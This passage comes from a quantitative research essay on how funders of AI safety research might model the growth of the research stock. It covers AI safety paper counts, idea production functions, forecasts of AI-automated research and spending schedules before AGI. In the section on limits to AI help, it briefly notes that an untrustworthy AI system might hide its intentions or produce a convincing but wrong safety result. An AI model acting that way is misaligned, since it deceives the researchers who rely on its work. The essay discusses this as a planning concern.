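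| 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | −1.40 | 0.28 | 0.83 |

The values run from −1.4 to 0.97. Cook guessed a 90 percent range of −1.5 to 1, so decades of economic research give the modeler about the same range. But the estimates also link the two exponents. A modeler who draws them independently might combine an η of 0.6 with an α of 0.9, which implies returns of 6. Doubling the research budget would then eventually multiply the stock by 64. It is better to draw η and r* and calculate α from them.

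The table is right only if the stock measures results, as productivity does. Cook and Corlouer measure research in units of effort, which changes the exponent. Suppose research effort simply accumulates, so that α is 0, and productivity is proportional to the stock raised to the power 0.32. Productivity then follows an idea production function with a φ of −2.1, the published US value. The same history therefore fits a strongly negative stock effect if the stock is measured in productivity, or no stock effect if it is measured in effort.

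If the stock is measured in units of effort, an α near 0 is a sensible starting point, because the growing difficulty of getting results belongs in the curve that turns research into a probability of success. A modeler who sets α to −2.1 and also flattens that curve because safety is hard would count the same difficulty twice.

None of these exponents directly supports a λR term, because they come from an equation in which output is zero without researchers. An estimated φ measures how much existing research helps researchers produce more, so using it as the appreciation exponent β would treat that help as growth that happens without them. Evidence for growth that the funder doesn't pay for has to come from the field itself.

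### Counting AI safety papers

Under exponential appreciation, the research added each year is a constant fraction of the stock at the start of the year. If papers were a good measure of research, the number published each year divided by the total from all earlier years would be roughly constant.

Silva and Oduro (2026) provide the data for such a test in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how safety research treats racism. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of accepted papers.

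Another classification from 2026 covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, but goes back to 2019. It found 9 safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020 and 31 in 2021. The table shows the later years.

| Year | Papers at ten conferences | As a share of earlier total | Papers at three conferences | As a share of earlier total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 126, including 2021 | – | 48 | 73 percent |
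| 2023 | 160 | 100 percent | 101 | 89 percent |
| 2024 | 580 | 181 percent | 370 | 172 percent |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 142 percent | 744 | 127 percent |

The ratio is far from constant. It roughly doubles between 2023 and 2024 and then falls, and chance variation in the counts is much too small to explain this. The two sets of figures are not independent, since the three conferences are among the ten and both classifications relied on models from the company DeepSeek, but the jump is large in both.

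Changing the appreciation exponent does not make the model fit the data. If outside research were proportional to R^β, the rise from 2023 to 2024 at the three conferences would require a β of about 2, which would make the stock infinite within a few years. The fall from 2024 to 2025 would require a β of about 0.7. Something other than the size of the stock must have changed. Silva and Oduro note that the rise fits accounts in which AI safety gained its institutional standing in 2023.

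Figures for 2026 are incomplete because they leave out NeurIPS. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers, 75 percent of the earlier total. If NeurIPS accepts about as many papers as in 2025 and 8.3 percent of them concern safety, as at the other two conferences, the ratio would be about 108 percent, a second year of decline.

The missing papers from before 2019 also inflate the ratios, mostly the early ones. If the field already had 50 relevant papers by then, the ratios from 2022 to 2025 fall to 41, 62, 140 and 117 percent, and the jump in 2024 looks even larger.

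Even a constant ratio would not have proved appreciation, because steadily growing budgets also produce a constant ratio. If budget growth raises yearly output by 25 percent a year, the ratio settles at 25 percent.

Even the lowest of these ratios gives absurd results when used as a forecast. If safety papers at the three conferences grew by 73 percent a year from their 2025 level, in about five years they would outnumber all the papers those conferences accepted in 2025.

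### Who writes the papers

Part of the growth in safety papers comes from the growth of machine learning as a whole. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 83-fold and the total number of accepted papers grew 4.5-fold, so the share of papers about safety grew about 18-fold. The growth of the conferences did not depend on the stock of safety research, and it would have produced more safety papers even if interest in safety had stayed the same.

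Most of the authors have no known tie to the organizations and funders that specialize in safety. In 2019, 4 of the 9 papers had no connection to any organization or funder on a list of these specialists. By 2026 the count was 804 of the 954 papers with available full text, or 84 percent. The list is incomplete, and the search missed an estimated 10 percent of affiliations, but correcting for that lowers the share only to about 83 percent. *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary of global publication data, gives a similar picture. The largest producers of safety articles are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

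A model of the specialized funders now leaves out most of the field's papers, which supports Cook and Corlouer's worry about outside research. The number of papers with a tracked connection grew 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, while the number without one grew 200-fold.

We can't tell from the counts how much of this outside research the funders caused. If early grants drew professors in by making the subject respectable, their papers belong in cR^β, the research that the field attracts, but if the professors came because language models had become important, their papers belong in y(t).

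A sudden jump across the whole field in a single year looks more like the effect of a common outside cause than a gradual response to the stock. This is a weak reason to put most of the outside work in y(t).

### Papers and staff measure effort

The papers published in a year are part of that year's inflow, and adding them up across years gives a stock of papers. The stock of useful research could grow much more slowly.

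A broader definition of safety research that includes older subjects gives the field a larger starting stock and slower growth. Silva and Oduro used a narrow definition centered on highly capable AI, then removed papers for which safety was only a side note, which cut the total from 3,172 to 2,182. Their models' labels for this second step were the least reliable part of the classification. Labels from another company's model matched on 85 percent of papers, but much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broader definition that, according to Silva and Oduro, also includes robustness and explainability.

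The size of the starting stock also depends on the topic. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, makes up 35 percent of the papers that Silva and Oduro confirmed. Interpretability, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make models misbehave) and alignment training together make up 72 percent. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers deal mainly with controlling untrusted AI, deception by AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks. A funder who cares most about those problems starts from a much smaller stock, although a lot of this work appears outside the main conferences.

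Quality may also have changed. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* describes most of the nearly 4,000 papers in its database as not substantive and says that most academics were writing for their careers, though this is one newcomer's impression. The useful share of papers cancels out of the ratio only if it stays constant. Suppose that half of the papers at the ten conferences were useful up to 2023, then 37.5 percent in 2024 and 25 percent in 2025. The ratios for useful papers would then be 100 percent in 2023, 136 percent in 2024 and 85 percent in 2025.

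The value of outside research depends on the same judgment. If the average paper with a tracked connection were worth ten papers without one, the tracked group would still have produced 65 percent of the useful research in 2026.

Staff numbers are an even more direct measure of effort. By one set of estimates, organizations that do technical AI safety research had about 620 staff in 2025, with a fitted growth rate of 21 percent a year since 2010. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and other nontechnical subjects, where linear growth fits the data well.

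These numbers probably miss many people. They leave out academics who work on safety outside safety organizations, and a member of one university center said its entry of 10 should have been about 18. The method also assumes that every organization has had its current size since it was founded, which inflates the early years and understates growth. The estimate for 2015 was about 50 people, but someone who was in the field at the time remembered no more than 30. Growth to 620 people in 2025 would be 29 percent a year from the higher figure and 35 percent from the lower.

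Combining the staff and paper counts in an idea production function would give a badly wrong result, because most of the papers came from people whom the staff count leaves out. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of papers at the ten conferences grew eightfold, while staff grew by perhaps 46 percent. If σ is 0.3, φ must be 1.14 to explain that growth, which implies a research explosion even with constant effort. But if the true number of contributors grew as fast as the papers, and σ is 1, then φ is 0 and the model does not explode.

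### From the data to a model

A modeler can get further by using each kind of evidence for the part of the model that it describes:

1. Decide whether the stock measures effort or results, and which problems it covers.
2. Count each year's inflow and split it between work that the planner funds and work by others. Weight the papers by usefulness if possible.
3. Run the constant-ratio test with more than one definition of safety and more than one guess about the years before the count begins.
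4. Forecast how many people will do the outside work, and base y(t) on that number.
5. Draw η and r* together and calculate α, or start with α at 0 if the stock measures effort.
6. Use λ for depreciation alone.

The evidence supports only wide ranges.

| Input | Range to test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r* | 0.25 to 3.5 | US productivity, computer chess and logic solvers |
| Spending exponent, η | 0.1 to 0.6 | Cook's guess, since nobody has estimated it for AI safety |
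| Appreciation rate, λ | −0.2 to −0.01 | Cook's guess, which includes the 2 to 7 percent yearly losses in the inventor survey |
| Share of machine-learning papers about safety in the long run | 8 to 25 percent | The 2026 share, and a guess at the upper end |
| Exponent for attracted research, β | 0 to 0.9 | No direct estimate |

Unlike a growth rate, the long-run share limits y(t). The ten conferences had accepted 2,182 safety papers by the end of 2025. If they kept accepting 1,282 a year, the total would be 16 times as large after 25 years, or 45 times as large at three times that pace. If the total instead grew 21 percent a year, the rate for technical staff, it would be 117 times as large after 25 years. At 142 percent a year, its growth rate in 2025, it would be about four billion times as large.

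New counts will narrow the forecast fairly quickly. If the yearly number of papers stays at its 2025 level, the ratio of each year's papers to the total from all earlier years will fall to 59 percent in 2026, 37 percent in 2027 and 27 percent in 2028.

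## Allowing for AI systems that do research

The main objection to exponential appreciation has been that nobody does the extra research. AI software may be an exception. A company that makes its software more efficient can run more AI systems on the same computers, and if those systems can do research, the efficiency gain also enlarges its research workforce.

### When a stock supplies its own researchers

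In the idea production function, dA/dt = θA^φI^σ, let A be the quality of AI software and suppose that AI systems do all the research. If twice as much A allows a company to run twice as many AI researchers, research effort I is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation, and including the constant of proportionality in θ, gives

dA/dt = θA^(φ+σ)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, θA^(φ+σ−1). It rises as A grows if φ+σ is above 1, and falls if it is below 1. When φ is below 1, φ+σ > 1 is equivalent to σ/(1−φ) > 1. The left side is r*, the returns to research, so growth accelerates only if r* is above 1. Each doubling of research effort then leads to more than one doubling of software, which supplies more than one doubling of effort.

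Suppose a stock grows by 10 percent a year at first and σ is 0.4. If φ is 0.5, returns are 0.8, φ+σ is 0.9, and the first three doublings take 7.2, 7.7 and 8.2 years. If φ is 0.7, returns are 1.33, φ+σ is 1.1, and the first three doublings take 6.7, 6.2 and 5.8 years. In this second case, the stock becomes infinite 100 years from the start.

These two cases follow the same paths as the power law with β at 0.9 and 1.1. But β was a guess about how many outsiders a field attracts, whereas φ+σ describes AI systems that a company runs on its own computers. Growth is exponential only if φ+σ is exactly 1, so even here λR would be right only by coincidence. The exponents that Erdil and colleagues fitted to computer chess add up to 0.91, so growth would slow if chess programs did their own research.

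### Forethought's two analyses

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed the same. It concludes that progress could plausibly keep accelerating through software improvements alone. It also examines two obstacles: fixed hardware limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months. More efficient software would ease both by reducing the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

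Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates this process. The research stock is the level of AI software, including algorithms, data and training methods. With the letters changed to match the idea production function, the equation is

dA/dt = θA^φ(L^w C^(1−w))^q

L is research labor, which is proportional to A because AI systems supply it. C is the computing power (compute) used for experiments, which stays constant. The weight w is how much labor matters relative to compute, and q is below 1 because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. The exponent σ is therefore wq.

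The median estimates are 0.75 for φ, 0.5 for w and 0.6 for q. If compute for experiments is held fixed, these give a σ of 0.3 and returns of 1.2, so growth accelerates, but each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. If compute could grow in step with software, σ would be 0.6 and returns would be 2.4.

The estimate of 1.2 starts from data on computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Forethought then makes five adjustments:

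- Up to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes models more capable.
- Up to 4, for improvements made after a model's initial training.
- Down to 3, because compute for experiments would stop growing.
- Down to 1.7, because researchers would no longer get larger computers on which to try new methods.
- Down to 1.2, because returns probably worsen as software improves.

Several of these are rough judgments, and the conclusion depends on them. If only the second adjustment were removed, the final figure would be about 0.83 and growth would slow. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates at first.

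Software can't improve forever, so the model includes a ceiling. Forethought estimates that when AI first automates its own research, software will be between 10^6 and 10^16 times less efficient than the best possible. Returns fall steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reach zero there. At the median, they drop below 1 about a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings, after a roughly 70-fold gain in efficiency.

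The ceiling matters because software progress would be so fast. Forethought assumes that full automation would speed it up by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Software currently doubles every three months in the model, so at the median the first doubling after automation would take 11 days. With returns of 1.2 and no ceiling, software would become infinitely good in about 11 months. With the ceiling, the simulations give a 57 percent chance of at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, within one year, and an 18 percent chance of at least ten years' worth.

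### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts earlier, while people still do much of the research, and allows computing power to grow. It measures progress by effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency. In the model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results.

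Faster coding helps less and less as researchers wait for computers to run their experiments, but better taste keeps helping because each experiment achieves more. The model's central uncertainty is therefore whether taste improves quickly enough to offset ideas becoming harder to find. With no growth in compute and no further help from coding, it does not at the median, where each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 percent longer than the one before. This corresponds to returns of about 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations.

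An earlier model by the same group contained an error similar to exponential appreciation. It implicitly assumed that software does not get harder to improve, so if AI assistance doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. With diminishing returns, a one-time doubling of research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Correcting this and lowering the estimates of how much early AI systems help moved the median forecast for fully automated coding about two years later.

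New data have since moved the forecasts back toward earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortens the estimated doubling time for the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo lowered his median from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. These revisions change the forecast of how soon AI takes over research, but they provide little evidence about whether progress accelerates afterward.

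### METR's eight-parameter model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses only eight. The stock is again software efficiency, and the equation, in the same letters as before, is

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^σ C^ζ A^φ

L is now human labor, ζ is the exponent on compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People do only the remaining tasks, so their labor goes 1/(1−f) times as far. At f = 0.5 they achieve twice as much, and at f = 0.99 a hundred times as much. The fraction f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute CA increases, but never reaches 1. Writing out the curve gives

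1/(1−f) = 1 + (CA/E)^v

where E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Once most tasks are automated, labor's contribution grows roughly as A^(σv). With human staff and compute held constant, growth can therefore accelerate only if σv is greater than 1−φ. In the ranges that METR uses, σv is at most 0.23 and 1−φ is at least 0.3, so this never happens. At the middle of those ranges, σv is about 0.07 and 1−φ is 0.65, which gives returns of only about 0.1.

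Progress is still very fast, because METR also assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold and human labor doubles each year until 2029. In most simulations, AI software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035. Growth can therefore be enormous even when returns are below 1 and acceleration can't sustain itself.

| Model | Research stock | Who does the research | What slows growth | Returns with compute fixed |
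|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Level of AI software | AI systems | Harder ideas, fixed compute and a ceiling on software | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
| AI Futures Project | Software efficiency, combined with growing compute | People and AI, then AI alone | Harder ideas, too little compute for experiments and limits to intelligence | About 0.8 at the median |
| METR | Software efficiency | People, on tasks AI cannot do | Harder ideas, tasks that are never automated and slower growth in staff and compute after 2029 | About 0.1 (at most 0.8) |

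All three models assume that ideas get harder to find, but only Forethought's central estimate of returns is above 1. The AI Futures Project's is a little below 1, and METR's is far below 1, partly because METR deliberately chose conservative assumptions about automation. Forethought and the AI Futures Project both allow for returns above or below 1, so a planner should probably run one case in which growth accelerates and one in which it slows.

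### How much AI speeds up research now

The best evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, a leading AI developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

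The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI assistance alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model. The group sharply shortened its timelines in response. An error this large is a good reason to distrust the model's earlier parameters, though the group had not settled which ones were wrong.

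A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward in three steps:

1. Training compute also contributes to progress and did not speed up as much, so software must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, software progress varies with the square root of labor. Labor must then have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
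3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so maintaining it takes more and more labor. This raises the estimate to about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

The second step assumes that experiment compute did not also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 and, after accounting for the extra compute, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. If progress has doubled, a 50 percent share on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.4, compared with Lifland and colleagues' 1.7.

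In Tadepalli's equation, making labor ten times as productive speeds up research 3.5-fold if compute stays the same, and tenfold if compute also rises tenfold. The difference matters for safety researchers outside the large companies, who may get the same AI models without the compute.

Randomized experiments avoid some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered one task, and because it compared two AI models, the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

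None of this shows whether returns are above 1. Replacing human labor with faster AI labor speeds up research once, regardless of returns, so Forethought estimates this initial speed-up separately. Evidence for the acceleration condition would have to show research continuing to speed up after AI had taken over most of the work, without faster growth in compute.

### Safety research as a separate stock

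The feedback loop in these models depends on what the research produces. Research that makes AI more capable can produce better AI researchers. A proof that a training method is safe, or a tool for inspecting a model, does not do more research by itself, so a safety field could double its findings without gaining any human or AI researchers.

Cook and Corlouer's definition of research complicates this a little, because it includes safe AI models that the safety community controls, and such a model could do safety research. But the model's abilities come mostly from capability research, and someone has to pay for the computers it runs on. Its work therefore belongs in the inflow that money buys, not in λR.

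AI assistance can instead enter the model as a productivity factor, m:

dR/dt = m(A)x^η R^α + λR

Here A is AI capability, which the funder mostly does not control, and m is how much more research a given budget produces with AI's help. The appreciation rate λ can stay negative. If the funder stops spending, the inflow stops, however capable AI has become. A separate term for outside research, y(t), needs its own productivity factor, since universities also use AI.

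Suppose the funder in the field that starts with 100 units spends enough each year to buy 5 units at today's productivity, with α and λ at zero. If m rises from 1 toward 10, with the gap between m and 10 shrinking by 10 percent a year, the stock reaches 937 units after 25 years. Exponential appreciation of 7.1 percent a year would give the same total but has the opposite implication for when to spend.

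| How AI's help enters the model | Stock after 25 years | A unit bought today, in year-25 units | Research from the same budget in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation, λ = 0.071 | 937 | 5.9 | 5 units |
| Productivity, m rising toward 10 | 937 | 1 | 46 units |

With appreciation, spending today is worth 5.9 times as much as the same spending in year 25, whereas with a productivity factor, spending in year 25 is worth 9.3 times as much as spending today. The two versions therefore differ by a factor of about 55 on the relative value of spending now and later, which matters most to the funder. A user who raises λ because AI will help with research will favor spending early when spending later is worth more.

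### What limits the help

Measurements of capability research are only a starting point for estimating m. Safety researchers also write code and train models, so much of the speed-up should carry over, but none of the measurements above is closer to their daily work than METR's fine-tuning task. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun to publish some of the numbers a modeler would want, including how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it allocates compute. A similar breakdown for safety teams would be even more useful.

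Estimates differ on how much compute limits research. Forethought reports that AI researchers interviewed for the AI 2027 scenario thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40 percent. This implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, half of the 0.45 in Tadepalli's equation. If the lower figure is right, a small safety group with good AI models could do well without a large computer cluster. But some safety experiments require training or studying the largest models, and the exponent understates how much a lack of compute limits a group that can't run them at all.

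Some experiments also take time no matter how many researchers are available. For example, a study of how a model's behavior changes over months of use can't finish in a week. Forethought expects more efficient software to shorten training runs, but this helps only where computation is the slow part.

Checking results may be the tightest limit. As Lorica points out, much of the evidence from Anthropic concerns tasks with clear answers, such as whether a script runs faster. It is much harder to score whether a model is hiding its intentions, and an untrustworthy AI system might produce a convincing but wrong safety result. If checking takes a quarter of researchers' time and they cannot safely hand it over, AI can make them at most four times as productive. If AI makes half the work ten times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, m is only 1.8.

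METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop capability research from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Safety research could also have a bottleneck even if capability research does not.

### Does AI's help add to human work or multiply it?

If AI systems eventually produce far more safety research than people ever did, the value of today's work will depend on whether AI research builds on it or is simply added to it.

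The forecasting models already represent labor in different ways. METR's model is multiplicative. People do the tasks that AI cannot, so doubling the human staff always doubles the effective labor, even when AI does 99 percent of tasks. Forethought's model replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900. If people kept working and their labor were added to that of the AI systems, the total would rise by about 0.1 percent.

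Forethought calculates that 30 times as many researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of 2.8, and that researchers who think 30 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of 5.5. Together, these changes would provide 900 times the labor but speed up progress by only a factor of 15. Estimating m by counting AI workers would therefore give far too high a number.

A funder deciding whether to pay for research now cares more about whether today's results will still matter than about future human labor. In the research equation, whether those results still matter depends on α, the stock effect on spending. If the research stock neither appreciates nor depreciates and the funder's later spending stays the same, the carry-forward multiplier is still (R(T)/R₀)^α, however m changes over time. The table assumes that AI-assisted work makes the research stock 100 times as large before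 AGI arrives.

| Stock effect on spending, α | Later units from one extra unit today | Effect of 10 percent more research today on the final stock |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.01 percent |
| 0 | 1 | +0.1 percent |
| 0.5 | 10 | +1 percent |
| 1 | 100 | +10 percent |

At α = 0 the help is purely additive, so early research keeps its absolute value but becomes a tiny share of the total. At α = 1 the help is purely multiplicative, and early research keeps its share. An early result is closer to the lower rows if it helps AI systems choose the right problems or gives them a reliable way to check their work. A finding about one current model, which an AI system could reproduce in an afternoon, is closer to the upper rows.

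Even purely additive early work can matter when AI systems produce most of the research. It loses its importance when they produce more than enough to solve the problem. Suppose that AI systems add 1,000 units to the field's initial 100, and that the funder's work would add another 125. On the success curve used earlier, where 500 units give an even chance, success is nearly certain with or without the funder's work. But if an even chance takes 1,500 units and the curve is equally steep, the funder's work raises the chance of success from 1.8 to 6.0 percent.

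### When safety research depends on capabilities

Cook and Corlouer assumed that progress in AI does not speed up safety research, and expected the assumption to have little effect on their results. That is harder to accept now. If m rises with capability, funders have a new reason to save money for the period when AI can help most.

Diminishing returns limit how much funders should save. Consider a funder with ten years' budget, whose money buys ten times as much research in the final year, because of AI, as in each of the first nine. At the default spending exponent of 0.3, an even budget gives 19 times the output of one year without AI. Spending everything in the final year gives 20 times, because a tenfold budget only doubles that year's output, which AI then multiplies by ten. The best schedule puts about 75 percent of the money in the final year and gives 24 times, only about a quarter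 more than the even budget. A funder who saves for the final year could lose most of this benefit if that year comes earlier than expected.

Capability progress also makes older safety research less useful, as in Gan's model, where knowledge decays as AI improves. A modeler who lets capability raise m but ignores this loss will overestimate the final stock. Both effects favor later research, so modeling them together strengthens the case for saving.

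Safety research can also speed up AI progress. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. Forethought lists it among the advances that made language models more useful. Safety spending that makes models more useful could bring AGI closer and leave less time for the rest of the safety work, so the AGI timeline would no longer be independent of the spending plan.

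The modeler should therefore make m depend on capability in each scenario instead of fixing one schedule by calendar year. Suppose the funder can buy 5 units of research a year without AI help, and m rises from 1 to 10 two years before AGI. If AGI arrives after 30 years, the funder gets 240 units in total. A calendar schedule that sets m to 10 from the start would give 1,500.

The calendar schedule could still be right if AI became very useful and then stalled. Given how much AI already helps at one company, this is plausible if AGI is decades away. But m would then stay roughly constant for most of the period, raising the output of each year's spending by about the same factor, so AI's help would no longer be a reason to delay spending.

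## Planning spending when AGI may be far off

A funder of safety research has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to save. If AGI is decades away, appreciation affects this decision in two opposite ways. Research that grows without further spending is worth buying early, because it has longer to compound. But a field that grows without further spending may also solve the problem by itself, in which case the funder's early purchases make no difference.

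### How compounding changes the schedule

Suppose that AGI arrives on a known date, T years from now, that α is 0, and that the funder wants the largest possible research stock on that date. A dollar that the funder saves until year t grows to e^(rt) dollars. If the funder is spending x a year by then, one more dollar buys ηx^(η−1) units of research, and each unit becomes e^(λ(T−t)) units by year T. Multiplying these gives the final research that one of today's dollars produces if the funder spends it in year t:

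e^(rt) × ηx^(η−1) × e^(λ(T−t))

Under the best schedule, this amount is the same for every year. If it were higher in one year than in another, the funder could get more research by moving a dollar between them. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to t therefore gives r − (1−η)g − λ = 0, where g is the yearly growth rate of spending. Rearranging gives

g = (r − λ)/(1 − η)

The table uses an interest rate of 8.5 percent and an η of 0.3. The last two columns show the funder's initial annual spending, as a percentage of its capital, if it plans to run out of money when AGI arrives.

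| Appreciation rate, λ | Yearly change in spending | Starting rate, AGI in 25 years | Starting rate, AGI in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | +16 percent | 1.3 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 0 | +12 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 0.05 | +5 percent | 6.0 percent | 4.2 percent |
| 0.1 | −2 percent | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| 0.2 | −16 percent | 25 percent | 25 percent |

The funder is in effect choosing between two investments, research and money, and spending falls over time only if research grows faster. Raising λ from −0.03 to 0.1 increases the starting spending rate ninefold if AGI is 25 years away, and about 70-fold if it is 50 years away.

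Slower growth laws have a weaker effect. Under the power law with β at 0.5, an extra unit grows by about 5 percent a year at first and 2.2 percent a year after 25 years, if the funder is small compared with the field. Spending should then rise by 5 percent a year at first and 9 percent later. A separate term for outside research, y(t), does not enter the formula, so a modeler who uses y(t) and keeps λ for depreciation gets the result in the first row of the table. If AI also makes each dollar of safety research 5 percent more productive every year, that 5 percent adds to the numerator, and spending should rise by 24 percent a year.

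### When nobody knows the date

A real funder does not know T. At the opposite extreme from a known date, AGI has the same chance h of arriving in every year, however long it has already taken. A unit of research then has the same expected time to compound whenever the funder buys it. Appreciation makes all research more valuable by the same factor, but gives no reason to buy it sooner. With d as the discount rate for other catastrophes, the formula becomes

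g = (r − h − d)/(1 − η)

and λ has dropped out. If h is 4.5 percent and d is 2 percent, the funder should start by spending 5.6 percent of its capital a year and raise its spending by 2.9 percent a year, whether λ is −0.03 or 0.05.

This result holds only while λ is below h + d, which is 0.065 here. At λ = 0.1, the research stock grows faster than the chance of AGI arriving late shrinks, so the expected final stock is infinite. Every plan's value in the model would then depend on what happens if AGI takes centuries. Actual AGI timelines fall between a known date and a constant yearly chance, and λ affects the schedule more when the range of likely arrival dates is narrower.

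In both formulas, every unit of research is equally useful. That is a poor assumption if some amount of research can be enough, as on an S-shaped success curve.

### When the field solves the problem by itself

In this example, a field starts with 100 units and at first gains 10 units a year from outsiders. The chance that AGI goes well is 2 percent at 100 units, 50 percent at 300 and 98 percent at 500. The table shows the results if the funder spends nothing. Its last column is for the case where AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 50 years.

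| Growth without the funder | 50 percent chance of success | 98 percent chance of success | Average chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | Year 11 | Year 16 | 79 percent |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | Year 15 | Year 25 | 71 percent |
| Constant inflow of 10 units | Year 20 | Year 40 | 60 percent |
| Constant inflow of 10 units, 3 percent depreciation | Year 65 | Never | 19 percent |
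| No inflow, 3 percent depreciation | Never | Never | 1 percent |

The last row uses the default settings of Cook and Corlouer's model. There, the funder's help is needed just as much if AGI arrives late as if it arrives early, while in the first row a late arrival requires no help from the funder. A user who makes λ positive to represent universities moves from one situation to the other. Depreciation cuts the average chance under constant inflow from 60 to 19 percent, a larger effect here than that of the choice between the first three growth laws.

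To see how the two effects of appreciation combine, suppose the funder makes a single purchase of 10 units, either today or in ten years. The next table shows how much each option adds to the average chance of success.

| Growth without the funder | 10 units today | 10 units in year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, λ = 0.1 | 1.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Power law, β = 0.5 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |
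| Constant inflow of 10 units | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |

Research bought today is worth almost the same under all three laws, because in each case it puts the field about a year ahead and AGI has a 2 percent chance of arriving in any particular year. Exponential growth makes the purchase more valuable around year 10 but shortens the period in which extra research helps, and these two effects cancel. They do not cancel for a later purchase, because by year 10 the exponential field is gaining 27 units a year and 10 more units put it only about four months ahead. Appreciation is therefore a reason to spend early here because it lowers the value of later research, while leaving the value of today's research almost unchanged.

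The cancellation depends on AGI being equally likely in every year. If AGI were certain to arrive in year 10, buying 10 units today would add 13 points under exponential growth and 2 points under constant inflow. If it were certain to arrive in year 25, the same purchase would add nothing under exponential growth and 4 points under constant inflow. A modeler who is unsure of both the growth law and the date therefore cannot tell which law makes early research more valuable.

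### The recommendations of 2022

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on risks from AI, and up to 35 percent in some cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent. The table gives the recommended average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, and how much the best schedule improves the discounted chance of success compared with spending 2 percent a year on research and 2 percent on influence.

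| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 percent a year (38 percent better) | 18 percent (18 percent better) | 15 percent (12 percent better) |
| Medium | 30 percent a year (39 percent better) | 12 percent (15 percent better) | 10 percent (12 percent better) |
| Hard | 35 percent a year (12 percent better) | 8 percent (6 percent better) | 5 to 6.5 percent (1.6 percent better) |

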